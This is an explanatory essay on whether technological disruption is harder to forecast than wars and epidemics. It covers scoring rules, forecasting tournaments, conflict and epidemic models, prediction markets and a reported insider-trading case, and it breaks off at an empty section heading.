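# Is technological disruption less forecastable than wars and pandemics?

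## What does it mean for a subject to be forecastable?

Forecasting means estimating, before the outcome is known, how likely an event is or what value a quantity will take. Governments and aid agencies forecast wars and epidemics, and companies and research funders forecast new technology. People often assume that technology is the hardest of these to forecast, because a defence ministry can list its rivals and a health ministry can list the known families of virus, but an invention that will disrupt an industry may not have a name yet. If they are right, plans for advanced AI should rely less on prediction than plans for pandemics do.

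Whether technological disruption is less forecastable than wars and pandemics depends on what "forecastable" means, which people who argue about predictability seldom say. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) complain in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* that rival claims are too vague to compare. Advocates of a method cite its success on easy cases, such as the number of flu cases in a city a few days ahead, as if it were evidence about hard ones, such as an avian flu pandemic months ahead. It is more useful to call a subject forecastable to the extent that people with the available information can predict it better than a simple rule of thumb does, over a stated period. Testing this requires a record of numerical forecasts and a way to score them, and scores for different subjects should be compared with caution.

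### Tournaments, markets and superforecasters

Forecasts made in vague words can't be scored. Hickman's *How Not To Predict The Future* recounts how Sherman Kent of the CIA asked 23 NATO analysts in the 1960s to turn the stock phrases of intelligence reports into numbers. "Probable" could mean a 30% chance to one reader and 80% to another. In a forecasting tournament, many people avoid this problem by giving probabilities for the same questions, which the organisers score once the outcomes are known.

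The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran his first forecasting tournament in 1984. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded the best-known one, which ran from 2011 to 2015 and asked about topics such as naval clashes in the South China Sea and the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed two years of it, covering more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, won the tournament. Each year it named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and had them work together.

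A superforecaster is someone with a top record on mostly short-range geopolitical questions. A domain expert is someone with professional knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. A person can be both and still forecast poorly in their own field. Hickman describes Marc Koehler, a former US diplomat who had worked on China for years. He earned the superforecaster title while doing badly on China questions and much better on Africa, where he had never worked. This is only one case, but it is a reason to check who made a failed forecast before concluding that the subject is hard to forecast.

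Prediction markets also produce probabilities, by letting people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at $0.60, the price implies a 60% chance (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). This is only an approximation. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analyzed 292 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket and found that a contract priced at 70 cents a month before the outcome corresponds to a true chance closer to 75%.

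### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

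Suppose an event has a true chance *q* and a forecaster says *f*. The score to expect is then

(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the forecaster's error. It is zero when *f* equals *q*, which is why the rule rewards people for stating what they believe. The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. For an event with a true chance of 50%, even a perfect forecaster should expect a score of 0.25.

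Some tournament papers use an older version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2. It adds the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", so scores are twice as large as on the 0-to-1 version. In an example from Mellers and colleagues (2015), a forecaster says 75% and the event happens, which scores 0.125 on the older version and 0.0625 on the 0-to-1 version. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the project's scores use the older version, so readers need to halve them before comparing them with 0-to-1 scores.

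### Why raw scores mislead across subjects

The chance term, *q*(1 − *q*), is small for rare events and large for events with even odds. Forecasters can therefore get good Brier scores on a subject full of rare events without any insight into it.

The remedy is to compare the forecaster with someone who knows only the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind have happened in the past. The skill score is the share by which the forecaster's error is smaller than that of such a simple baseline on the same questions. Take one set of questions where 2% of the events happen and another where half do:

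| Share of events that happen | Score for always stating that share | Forecaster's score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.018 | about 8% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 40% |

The forecaster looks eight times better on the rare events than on the even-odds questions if we compare raw scores. But they improved on the baseline very little for the rare events and a great deal for the even-odds questions.

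Mixing the two kinds of question makes the problem worse, because the average score can hide skill at predicting rare events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips averages about 0.125. Another, who has no insight into the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin-flip questions, gets a better average of about 0.1, even though the first would be more useful to anyone worried about catastrophes.

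Forecasters who choose their own questions can also improve their average score by skipping uncertain ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster whose average score is *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question with a probability between *p* and 1 − *p*, even when they know the probability exactly. If their average is 0.16, they should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%.

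The accuracy of a forecast can depend much more on the question than on the forecaster. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) gave 40 questions from a prediction market to seven leading AI language models. Differences between questions explained about 85% of the variation in scores, while differences between models explained 0.5%. The models probably differ less from one another than seven people would, so the 0.5% figure may not apply to humans. Still, the question also mattered much more than the model in the two other question sets they tried, one of which consisted of conflict counts.

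Most methods of correcting for question difficulty are meant for comparing forecasters rather than subjects. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average score on each question and divides by the spread. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, has an adjusted score that subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, as described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). Both corrections make it fairer to compare two forecasters who answered different questions. They are useless for comparing subjects, because if technology questions are harder, the corrections remove the evidence.

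Skill scores have weaknesses too. A base rate depends on which past cases someone chooses as similar, known as the reference class. This choice is easy for rain in April. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2023 that analysts can compare the Syrian civil war only with earlier civil wars, which are few and unlike one another. Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine have a precedent in the Cuban Missile Crisis, but the circumstances were very different. Choosing a class that gives a weak baseline makes the forecaster look more skilled. A baseline calculated from the final outcomes of the questions being tested, like the 2% in the table, is too strong because it uses information nobody had in advance.

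Small samples also make skill hard to measure. A hundred questions at a 2% base rate contain about two events. A forecaster who says 2% throughout, except for a lucky 10% on one of those two, earns a skill score of about 8%. Luck can matter a lot even when the questions are more balanced. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, chance alone can give the gap between their average scores over *N* questions a standard deviation of up to δ/√*N*. For two people who typically differ by 20 percentage points, over 100 questions, that is 0.02, so a gap much under 0.04 is weak evidence that one forecaster is better. This bound assumes that the questions are independent, but a single election can settle dozens of political questions at once, and a single breakthrough might do the same for questions about AI.

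### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is useful because a planner can take the forecaster's probabilities at face value, but a well-calibrated forecaster can still have little foresight. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will be chosen. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. On this tiny sample the second observer's calibration looks worse, because one in five of the front-runners won rather than one in ten. But their Brier score, where lower is better, is about 14% lower.

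A finding that forecasters are "well calibrated on war" may mean only that they have learned how rare war is. Calibration also varies with the subject and the time left before the outcome. Le found that political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50% at almost every point before the outcome, while weather prices were too close to 0% or 100% in the last two days. The six subjects in that analysis do not include technology.

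### Different horizons, different baselines

A forecast's horizon is the time between making the forecast and resolving its question. Accuracy falls as the horizon grows. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were 80 days ahead. In his earlier tournaments, with questions reaching five years ahead, hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance, and those who did could not beat simple extrapolation. Conflict questions often close within months, while many of the technology questions that people care about run for years or decades, so a raw comparison of accuracy would mostly reflect the difference in horizon.

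The choice of baseline can just as easily decide whether the same forecasts look skilful or mediocre. For quantities, the simplest baseline is the no-change forecast, which assumes the present value will persist. Trend extrapolation, which extends the recent rate of change, is usually harder to beat where growth is steady. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 AI models on forecasting infections in a simulated epidemic. Nineteen beat a baseline that added the growth seen in other simulated outbreaks to the current count, but only seven beat the standard textbook equations for an epidemic, run forward from the same starting point.

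### The questions nobody asked

Forecasting tournaments score only the questions that somebody thought to write and the organisers chose to include. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the IARPA tournament deliberately used questions that would resolve soon, about events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely. The organisers left out questions that were too hard to be informative, such as whether the stock market would rise tomorrow, or too easy, such as whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people tomorrow. This selection suits the training of analysts, but Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledge that the tournament's success therefore provides little information about rare disasters.

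Other collections of questions are skewed in different ways. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulate, about half follow a few templates about counts from a database of armed conflict, while 259 concern science and technology. When researchers write questions after the fact from old news reports, the set leans towards things that happened, because newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen.

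A more serious problem is that nobody can forecast an event that nobody has imagined. Tetlock recalls that 1960s reports by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, predicted permanent lunar bases and a single cure for cancer by now, but missed the Internet, the rise of China and the collapse of the Soviet Union. A Brier score over RAND's predictions would have counted the lunar bases as an error and left out the Internet. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede that they have no objective way to ensure that people pick the right early warning signs.

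This gap may well be wider for technology. Anyone with a list of states can write a question about each pair of them going to war. Tetlock and colleagues point out that microbiology textbooks had warned of a catastrophe like COVID-19 two decades earlier, so someone could have written a question about a pandemic. But to write a question about the Internet before it existed, someone would have had to work out much of the idea already. The Soviet collapse is on the same list of misses, though, so politics evidently has unasked questions too. Accuracy scores can't show which subject has more of them, and any finding that technology forecasts are as accurate as war forecasts applies only to technologies that people had thought of.

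### Hard to forecast, or badly forecast so far

If forecasters still show less skill on technology after all these corrections, there are two possible reasons. The uncertainty may be reducible, meaning that better data, better models or more practice would shrink it, or it may be irreducible, meaning that no available knowledge or skill could remove it. The irreducible part is the *q*(1 − *q*) in the formula above. Martin and colleagues illustrate the difference with the return of a comet and the roll of a die. Astronomers who miss a comet can improve their calculations, but a gambler who knows everything about the die still has only a one-in-six chance of predicting the roll.

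Separating forecasting error from chance requires knowing an event's true probability, but the real world runs only once. Lee and colleagues therefore used a computer strategy game in which five civilisations compete. They paused the game, replayed it 1,000 times from the same point, and took the share of replays in which an event occurred as its true probability. Measured against these probabilities, the best of the 24 models had an average error of 0.103 on questions of middling likelihood, while a simple base rate from other games had an error of 0.074. So the models forecast these questions badly, and better forecasts were possible. The base rate did better at least partly because it used the results of other games, which the models had no access to.

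Nobody can run this check outside a simulator, so people should be slow to call anything unforecastable. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that such verdicts always depend on the information available. An outcome that is hard to predict with today's data may be easy to predict with tomorrow's, and researchers cannot know when they have removed all the reducible error. A poor record therefore shows only that a subject has been forecast badly so far. Separate grounds are needed to claim that it is hard to forecast in principle.

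### Kinds of question within each subject

Yan and Rahal also observe that rewording a question changes how much its answer depends on chance. For example, *whether* someone will have a child is easier to predict than *when*. Forecastability is therefore a property of questions more than of subjects, and "war", "disease" and "technology" each cover several kinds of question.

| Subject | Kind of question | Example | Natural baseline |
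|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | Start | Will one state invade another within a year? | Base rate among similar pairs of states |
| Armed conflict | Course | How many people will the fighting kill next month? | No-change forecast |
| Epidemics | Emergence | Will a new virus cause a pandemic within five years? | Base rate of past pandemics |
| Epidemics | Spread | How many patients will hospitals admit in two weeks? | No-change forecast or epidemic equations |
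| Technology | Milestone | Will a machine do a stated thing for the first time by 2030? | Base rate of comparable goals, if a reference class exists |
| Technology | Performance trend | What will a battery cost per unit of storage in three years? | Trend extrapolation |
| Technology | Impact | How many people will a new tool put out of work? | No-change forecast or trend extrapolation |

How forecastable a subject is depends mainly on whether the process is already under way. Martin and colleagues separate forecasts made before a process begins from those that "peek" at its early stages. For example, a film's opening weekend is a very good guide to its total takings, but a studio doesn't have that figure when it decides which film to make. Forecasts that peek are generally much more accurate, because what is already large tends to keep growing. Forecasters can peek when they predict the course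 of a war, the spread of a disease or a performance trend. They mostly can't when they predict the start of a war or the emergence of a disease, though troops massing at a border are a kind of early stage too.

Some technological milestones are points on a curve that engineers have tracked for years, such as a test score rising steadily towards a threshold, and a forecaster can extend the curve to estimate a date. Others, such as the first working example of a new kind of machine, have no curve to extend. The fair comparison for those is with the outbreak of a war or the appearance of a new disease. Comparing them with next week's flu admissions would make technology look unforecastable mainly because the questions are of different kinds.

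Questions about a technology's impact on revenue, work, security or public opinion fit least well into any such pairing. A forecaster who correctly predicts what a machine will do can still be wrong about its price, how the law will treat it, or how many people will want it.

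## How well can wars and political crises be forecast?

Skilled forecasters can predict many political events a few months ahead, and statistical models are good at predicting where existing wars will continue. Neither people nor models have shown much skill at predicting when a new war will start. Political forecasts several years ahead have mostly been poor.

### Political experts

The evidence for the poor long-range record comes mainly from Tetlock's first tournaments, which ran for about two decades. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Hickman writes that he asked government officials, journalists and academics for numerical probabilities of political events, and put the same questions to informed laypeople. According to AI Impacts, many of the experts did worse than chance.

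Tetlock scored calibration separately from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A formal statistical model did much better than any of the humans. Even a rule that extended the recent trend in each case beat every human, so the experts would have had negative skill scores against it.

The experts who forecast worst, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, explained most events with one big theory and were confident in their forecasts. Those he called foxes drew on many small ideas, doubted their own ability to forecast, and did less badly.

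These results show that experts forecast politics badly, but politics must still be partly forecastable, because the trend rule could not have succeeded otherwise. Hickman also points out that the study did not compare the experts with superforecasters, whom Tetlock identified only later.

### What the tournaments added

IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, held from 2011 to 2015, tested whether better methods could improve forecasts. Five teams and a control group competed, mostly on questions that would resolve in between a month and a year. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, analysed the yes-or-no questions answered by the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. On 303 of these questions, 9,480 people made 694,442 forecasts, between 1 and 549 days before the question closed. One question was whether Serbia would officially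 become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011.

Many of the volunteers forecast well. In the second year, the best superforecaster scored 0.14 on the older, 0-to-2 Brier scale, while someone who gave even odds to every option would have scored 0.53. AI Impacts calculates that a person who is always 93% confident, and right 93% of the time, would score about 0.14. Participants in general were on the correct side of 50% on three days out of four. But even odds is a weak baseline, and someone who always bet on the status quo would probably have beaten it too.

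The superforecasters' success was not mainly luck, since about 70% of those who earned the title in one year earned it again in the next. The project also found several ways to improve everyone else's forecasts:

- **Training.** The organisers gave some volunteers, chosen at random, about an hour of instruction in probability and common biases. The trained group was more accurate in all four years. Of the principles taught, only one had a clear link with success, which was to compare the question with similar past cases.
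- **Teams.** People working in teams had Brier scores about 23% better than people working alone. Prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%.
- **Aggregation.** The project combined its volunteers' forecasts into one, which did at least as well as the best individual superforecasters.

Combining forecasts takes more than averaging them. In Martin's version, the average gives more weight to people who have been accurate and who update often. A formula then moves the average *p* away from 50%:

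*p*¹·⁵ / (*p*¹·⁵ + (1 − *p*)¹·⁵).

Moving a group's combined forecast further from 50%, so that 70% becomes 78% and 90% becomes 96%, helps because forecasters have different pieces of evidence. If ten people each arrive at 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more than 70% confident.

The project's forecasts were also 25% to 30% better than those of a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, where analysts had access to classified information. Hickman notes that researchers still disagree about how much of the gap between superforecasters and intelligence analysts comes from how the forecasts were combined.

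IARPA then ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether statistical models could help crowds forecast. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on a trial from April to November 2019, in which 1,085 people forecast 398 questions that stayed open for 87 days on average. The best hybrid system scored 0.3065 on the 0-to-2 scale, about 10% better than the best human-only control, which scored 0.3398. Most of this gain came from having more forecasters and a better way of combining their forecasts. Adding the models' forecasts at the last stage supplied only about 3% of the gain, although some of the forecasters had already seen the models' output.

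The trial included questions on battle deaths, flu cases, oil prices and cybersecurity breaches, so it is relevant to comparisons between subjects. Benjamin and colleagues found no consistent differences by topic. But they had standardised the scores within each question, so their results would not show whether everyone did badly on the conflict questions.

Crowds can also overreact to news. Hickman describes a question about whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023, posted on INFER, a forecasting platform that the US government uses. In February that year, forecasters noticed that the ruling junta had published election rules and planned to test voting machines. The crowd's probability rose from 35% on 10 February to 58% on 6 March. No further signs of an election appeared, and by December the forecast was close to zero.

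### Why continuing wars are easier to forecast than new ones

Tournaments cover politics in general, so we can learn little from their scores about forecasting war in particular. Better evidence comes from the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a statistical model that forecasts deaths in armed conflict month by month. Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) developed it. The VIEWS team has also run two competitions for rival models.

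*Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) describes the first competition, in which 15 teams predicted how monthly deaths in Africa would change over the next two to seven months. The competition measured change on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 100 to 270 deaths counted about the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700.

The organisers have given different impressions of the results. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) wrote in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that models could predict changes better than a baseline. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that most of the models were less accurate than a no-change forecast on common measures. Both statements can be true, because a few models did beat the no-change forecast.

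Teams in the second competition had to forecast a range of possible death tolls with probabilities, because a single number can hide a small risk of many deaths. For example, if a peaceful country has a 1% chance of fighting that kills 120 people next month and a 99% chance of no deaths, the average is only 1.2 deaths. Thirteen teams entered, and could forecast for every country, for squares about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East, or for both. They used data up to April 2024 to predict each month from July 2024 to June 2025.

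In February 2025, more than halfway through the forecast period, PRIO reported interim standings in which a simple benchmark called Conflictology was ahead of every team in both the country and local rankings. Conflictology reuses the numbers of deaths recorded in the recent past as its forecast, without modeling the causes of war. This is roughly a no-change forecast with a range around it.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the approaches that came closest to Conflictology in the local ranking. In earlier tests on data from 2018 to 2023, its models beat benchmarks based on conflict history almost every time, though by small margins. Their advantage was clearest in countries that had some violence during the year. The same approach then trailed Conflictology when forecasting events that had not yet happened, which is a reason to give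 more weight to forecasts made in advance than to tests on old data.

Forecasts based on recent deaths are hard to beat because war and peace both tend to persist. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) reports that in most models, a conflict's own history provides up to 90% of the power to explain how severe it will be. Hegre and colleagues found no deaths in 87% of country-months, so a forecast of "no deaths" is right in most places, and "about as many as last month" is often close in the rest.

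Both rules fail when a war starts or suddenly grows, which is when a warning would be most useful. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts eight international conflicts in 2025, up from four in 2024. A no-change forecast for 2025 would have been right about nearly every pair of states but would have missed every new conflict. PRIO published a VIEWS forecast for 2026 in which the highest figures are all for wars that were already under way: 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, and 4,300 in Sudan.

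Forecasting questions about conflict also often resolve in favour of the status quo. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes 40 questions from ForecastBench about whether violent events in a country would rise above a threshold within 30 days. Only five resolved "yes", so a forecaster who always said "no" would have been right 35 times without knowing anything about the countries.

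### Knowing where but not when

Mittermaier and colleagues write that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out there. The first ability improves accuracy scores only slightly. Suppose five of 1,000 peaceful places will see fighting next month. One forecaster gives every place a 0.5% chance. Another gives 80 places a 5% chance each and the rest about 0.1%. If four of the five outbreaks happen in those 80 places, an aid agency would find the second forecast far more useful, because it could focus on 8% of the places. But the second forecaster's Brier score would be only about 3.5% better than the first's. Small differences in score between conflict models can therefore matter more than their size suggests, as Mittermaier and colleagues also found when they tested their scoring methods on simulated data.

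Models struggle with timing partly because many causes of conflict, such as poverty or weak government, change slowly. These causes can help explain why one country is at more risk than another, but not why fighting starts in March rather than October. Death counts do change from month to month, so models rely heavily on them and tend to repeat the recent past. For example, *The geometry of conflict* (2026) shows that the VIEWS forecast for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023 looked like a blurred version of the previous year's map. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths each in 19 map squares, but only seven squares had that many. A rival model called ShapeFinder predicted eight such squares. This is a single example from the paper that presents ShapeFinder, so it may overstate that model's advantage.

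Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent randomness of war may come from missing information, such as what the key people intend to do. If they are right, better information could in principle reduce some of the uncertainty about new wars, though leaders planning an attack have good reasons to hide their intentions.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 shows how much a forecast can depend on judging a leader's intentions. Russia had massed troops near the border for months, and commercial satellite images showed the buildup. The US government warned publicly that an attack could come soon, while Ukraine's president urged people not to panic and several European governments doubted that Russia would go ahead. An invasion was clearly possible, but observers disagreed about whether Vladimir Putin would order one. A model that relied on recent deaths would have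 predicted that the low-level fighting in eastern Ukraine would continue. Now that the war is under way, the same method gives a reasonable first estimate of the next month's deaths.

### The Maduro market and insider trading

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. People had been trading a contract on the prediction market Polymarket that would pay out if he was out of office by 31 January. This is a rare case where court documents show the price of such a contract before a military operation.

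US authorities allege that one of the buyers had helped to plan the raid. The Justice Department announced the arrest of a special forces soldier, Van Dyke, on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) reports that prosecutors and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the US, accuse him of using classified information to buy about $33,934 of contracts on Maduro's fate. Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market* adds that he allegedly bought more than 436,000 shares of the January contract between December and January, and made over $404,000. This was the CFTC's first insider-trading case over contracts on events.

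These figures imply that he paid at most about 8 cents a share on average, so the market put the chance of Maduro's removal by the end of January at roughly 8% or less. A forecast of 8% for an event that happens has a Brier score of about 0.85, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But one such miss is weak evidence against the market, because about one in twelve events priced at 8 cents should happen even if its prices are perfectly calibrated.

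Insider trading can also make a market look much better at forecasting than it is. Suppose outsiders put the chance of an attack at 8%, and someone who knows the plan buys until the price reaches 60 cents the day before. Other traders may notice the purchases and copy them. When the attack comes, the market's final Brier score is 0.16 instead of 0.85. Someone reading the record later might credit the crowd's analysis for a score that came from inside information.

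This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale while Van Dyke was buying, since his average price stayed low. He had reason to keep it low, because a higher price would have reduced his profit. Still, the case shows that people who know about an operation may trade on it, and researchers who compare markets across subjects need to account for this. Somebody always knows about a planned attack in advance, which isn't true of a new virus jumping from animals to people. A good market record on military operations might therefore reflect leaks rather than any general ability to forecast wars.

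### How far ahead political forecasts work

The best evidence of forecasting skill comes from forecasts that look less than a year ahead. AI Impacts judges that political events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead, but much less so at five, ten or twenty years.

Short-range forecasters do best when they give enough weight to the status quo. In September 2022, the crowd on INFER gave Xi Jinping a 94% chance of still leading the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. Hickman listed the ways Xi could lose the post, added up their small probabilities, and put his chance of keeping it at only 72%. Xi kept the post, and Hickman now considers that forecast a mistake. Forecasters can easily think of many ways for a government to fall and forget how rarely any of them happens in a given three months.

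Even after a war has started, its course is harder to forecast further ahead. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) simulated possible civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, and found a very wide range of final death tolls for each, because fighting can escalate or fade from year to year. Governments and aid agencies can therefore put some trust in forecasts that a leader will survive the next few months or that a current war will continue, but much less in forecasts of when the next war will begin or how large it will become.

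## How well can epidemics be forecast?

Once an epidemic is under way, forecasters can usually predict its next few weeks more accurately than they would by assuming no change. They do badly when cases suddenly start to climb or fall, which is when hospitals most need a warning. Predicting whether a local outbreak will become a pandemic is harder, and nobody has shown that they can predict when a new pathogen will emerge.

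Most of the evidence comes from forecasts of the next few weeks, because health agencies publish new counts every week and researchers can score thousands of forecasts against them. Pandemics are so rare that researchers can score almost no forecasts of them.

### The next few weeks

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, has run a flu forecasting contest called FluSight since 2013. In April 2020 it launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The two projects work similarly. Each week, research groups and companies forecast counts such as hospital admissions in every state, up to four weeks ahead. They submit a range of possible counts with probabilities. The organisers combine these into one forecast, called an ensemble, by taking the median at each probability level, so one extreme forecast has little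 effect. For example, if three teams see a 90% chance of fewer than 400, 500 and 900 admissions respectively, the ensemble uses 500.

The usual measure of error is the weighted interval score, where lower is better. It penalises wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome. A 95% range adds 2.5% of its width to the score, plus the distance from its nearest end to the outcome if the outcome falls outside it. For example, a range of 100 to 300 admissions adds 5 points if hospitals admit 250 people, and 55 points if they admit 350. The full score averages such amounts over several ranges, together with the error of the middle estimate.

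*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of US deaths. The ensemble clearly beat the no-change forecast, but nine of the individual models did not. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives comparable figures for flu admissions in three recent seasons. The table shows averages across states and horizons.

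| Forecast | Period | Ensemble's error compared with a no-change forecast | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths | April 2020 to October 2021 | 39% lower | 90% |
| Flu admissions | 2022–23 | 27% lower | 81% |
| Flu admissions | 2023–24 | 26% lower | 92% |
| Flu admissions | 2024–25 | 40% lower | 91% |

The flu ensemble looks most skilful in 2024–25 when compared with a no-change forecast, but its raw error was also the highest of the three seasons. Admissions changed quickly that winter and peaked more than once, which raised the no-change forecast's error even more than the ensemble's.

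The best model's advantage over a no-change forecast of COVID-19 deaths also increased with the horizon, even though its errors grew. One week ahead, the no-change forecast had an average error of 35.8, and the best model's was 24.9, or 30% lower. Four weeks ahead, the no-change forecast's error was 70.1, and the best model's was 39.9, or 43% lower. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead. Their errors were around three to four times as large as at one week, mostly because they underestimated how much deaths could rise.

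Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because people who die of COVID-19 have often tested positive weeks earlier. Case counts therefore give advance notice of deaths, but the usual health data contain no equivalent early signal for cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that only about a third of teams beat the no-change forecast for cases at state level, though the ensemble did. In Germany and Poland, even the ensemble did not beat the no-change forecast three and four weeks ahead, according to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*.

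Forecasters may still have room to improve. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) used AI to write models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 2024–25. Their average error was 26, against 29 for the official ensemble. The comparison was made after the season ended, and the models may do less well in live forecasting, as some of the conflict models did. Experience may also help. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that teams with more years in the contest tended to be more accurate, with a statistically significant link in four of the ten seasons. But this may be because weaker teams dropped out.

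### Missing the turning points

In some weeks, the forecasts did far worse than their averages. When COVID-19 cases surged in November 2020, the ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the state counts. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures of this kind. In the last set it published, as the Omicron variant spread, case counts in most places fell outside the 95% range at every forecast horizon.

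Flu forecasts fail in the same way. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* that in the worst week of late 2022, only 29% of outcomes fell within the one-week-ahead 95% ranges. For four-week-ahead forecasts, the lowest share was 15%. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the next season's ensemble beat 27 of 28 individual models, but its 50% range missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* reports that accuracy dropped again during rapid changes that winter.

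Part of the problem comes from combining models. When admissions are rising steeply, some models predict a continued rise and others predict a peak, so the median falls in between. Ensembles therefore tend to predict too few admissions during a rise and too many during a decline. The individual models' prediction ranges were also too narrow. Lopez and colleagues found that while cases were rising or falling, the no-change forecast beat most teams' forecasts because its ranges were wider, even though it wrongly predicted a flat line.

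But judging forecasters only on turning points would be a mistake. Cramer and colleagues point out that it would favour a model that predicts dramatic changes every week and is usually wrong.

### When people respond to the forecast

An epidemic forecast can change the course of the epidemic, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the storm. If a forecast of rising cases leads people to stay at home, or a government to close schools, fewer people catch the disease and the forecast turns out too high. A reassuring forecast can have the opposite effect.

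Small changes in behaviour can greatly change the size of an epidemic because infections multiply. Suppose 1,000 people infect an average of 1.5 others each, who do the same. There will be about 5,060 infections in the fourth round. If a warning leads everyone to cut their contacts by 40%, each person will infect an average of 0.9 others, and there will be about 660 infections in the fourth round. The original forecast would be nearly eight times too high even if the forecaster understood the virus perfectly.

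On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody took any action against COVID-19. The UK went into lockdown a week later, and the official death toll for the year was about 75,000. Because the estimate assumed no response, nobody can judge its accuracy by comparing it with the actual toll.

The Forecast Hub tried to avoid this problem by asking teams to allow for all possible changes in behaviour and policy. But only seven of the 28 models of deaths that Cramer and colleagues evaluated explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change, as did three of the 26 models of cases that Lopez and colleagues evaluated. In Germany and Poland, most models of cases did not reliably beat the no-change forecast in autumn 2020, when governments were changing restrictions quickly. Forecasting an epidemic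 more than a few weeks ahead therefore depends partly on predicting political decisions.

### Experts and crowds

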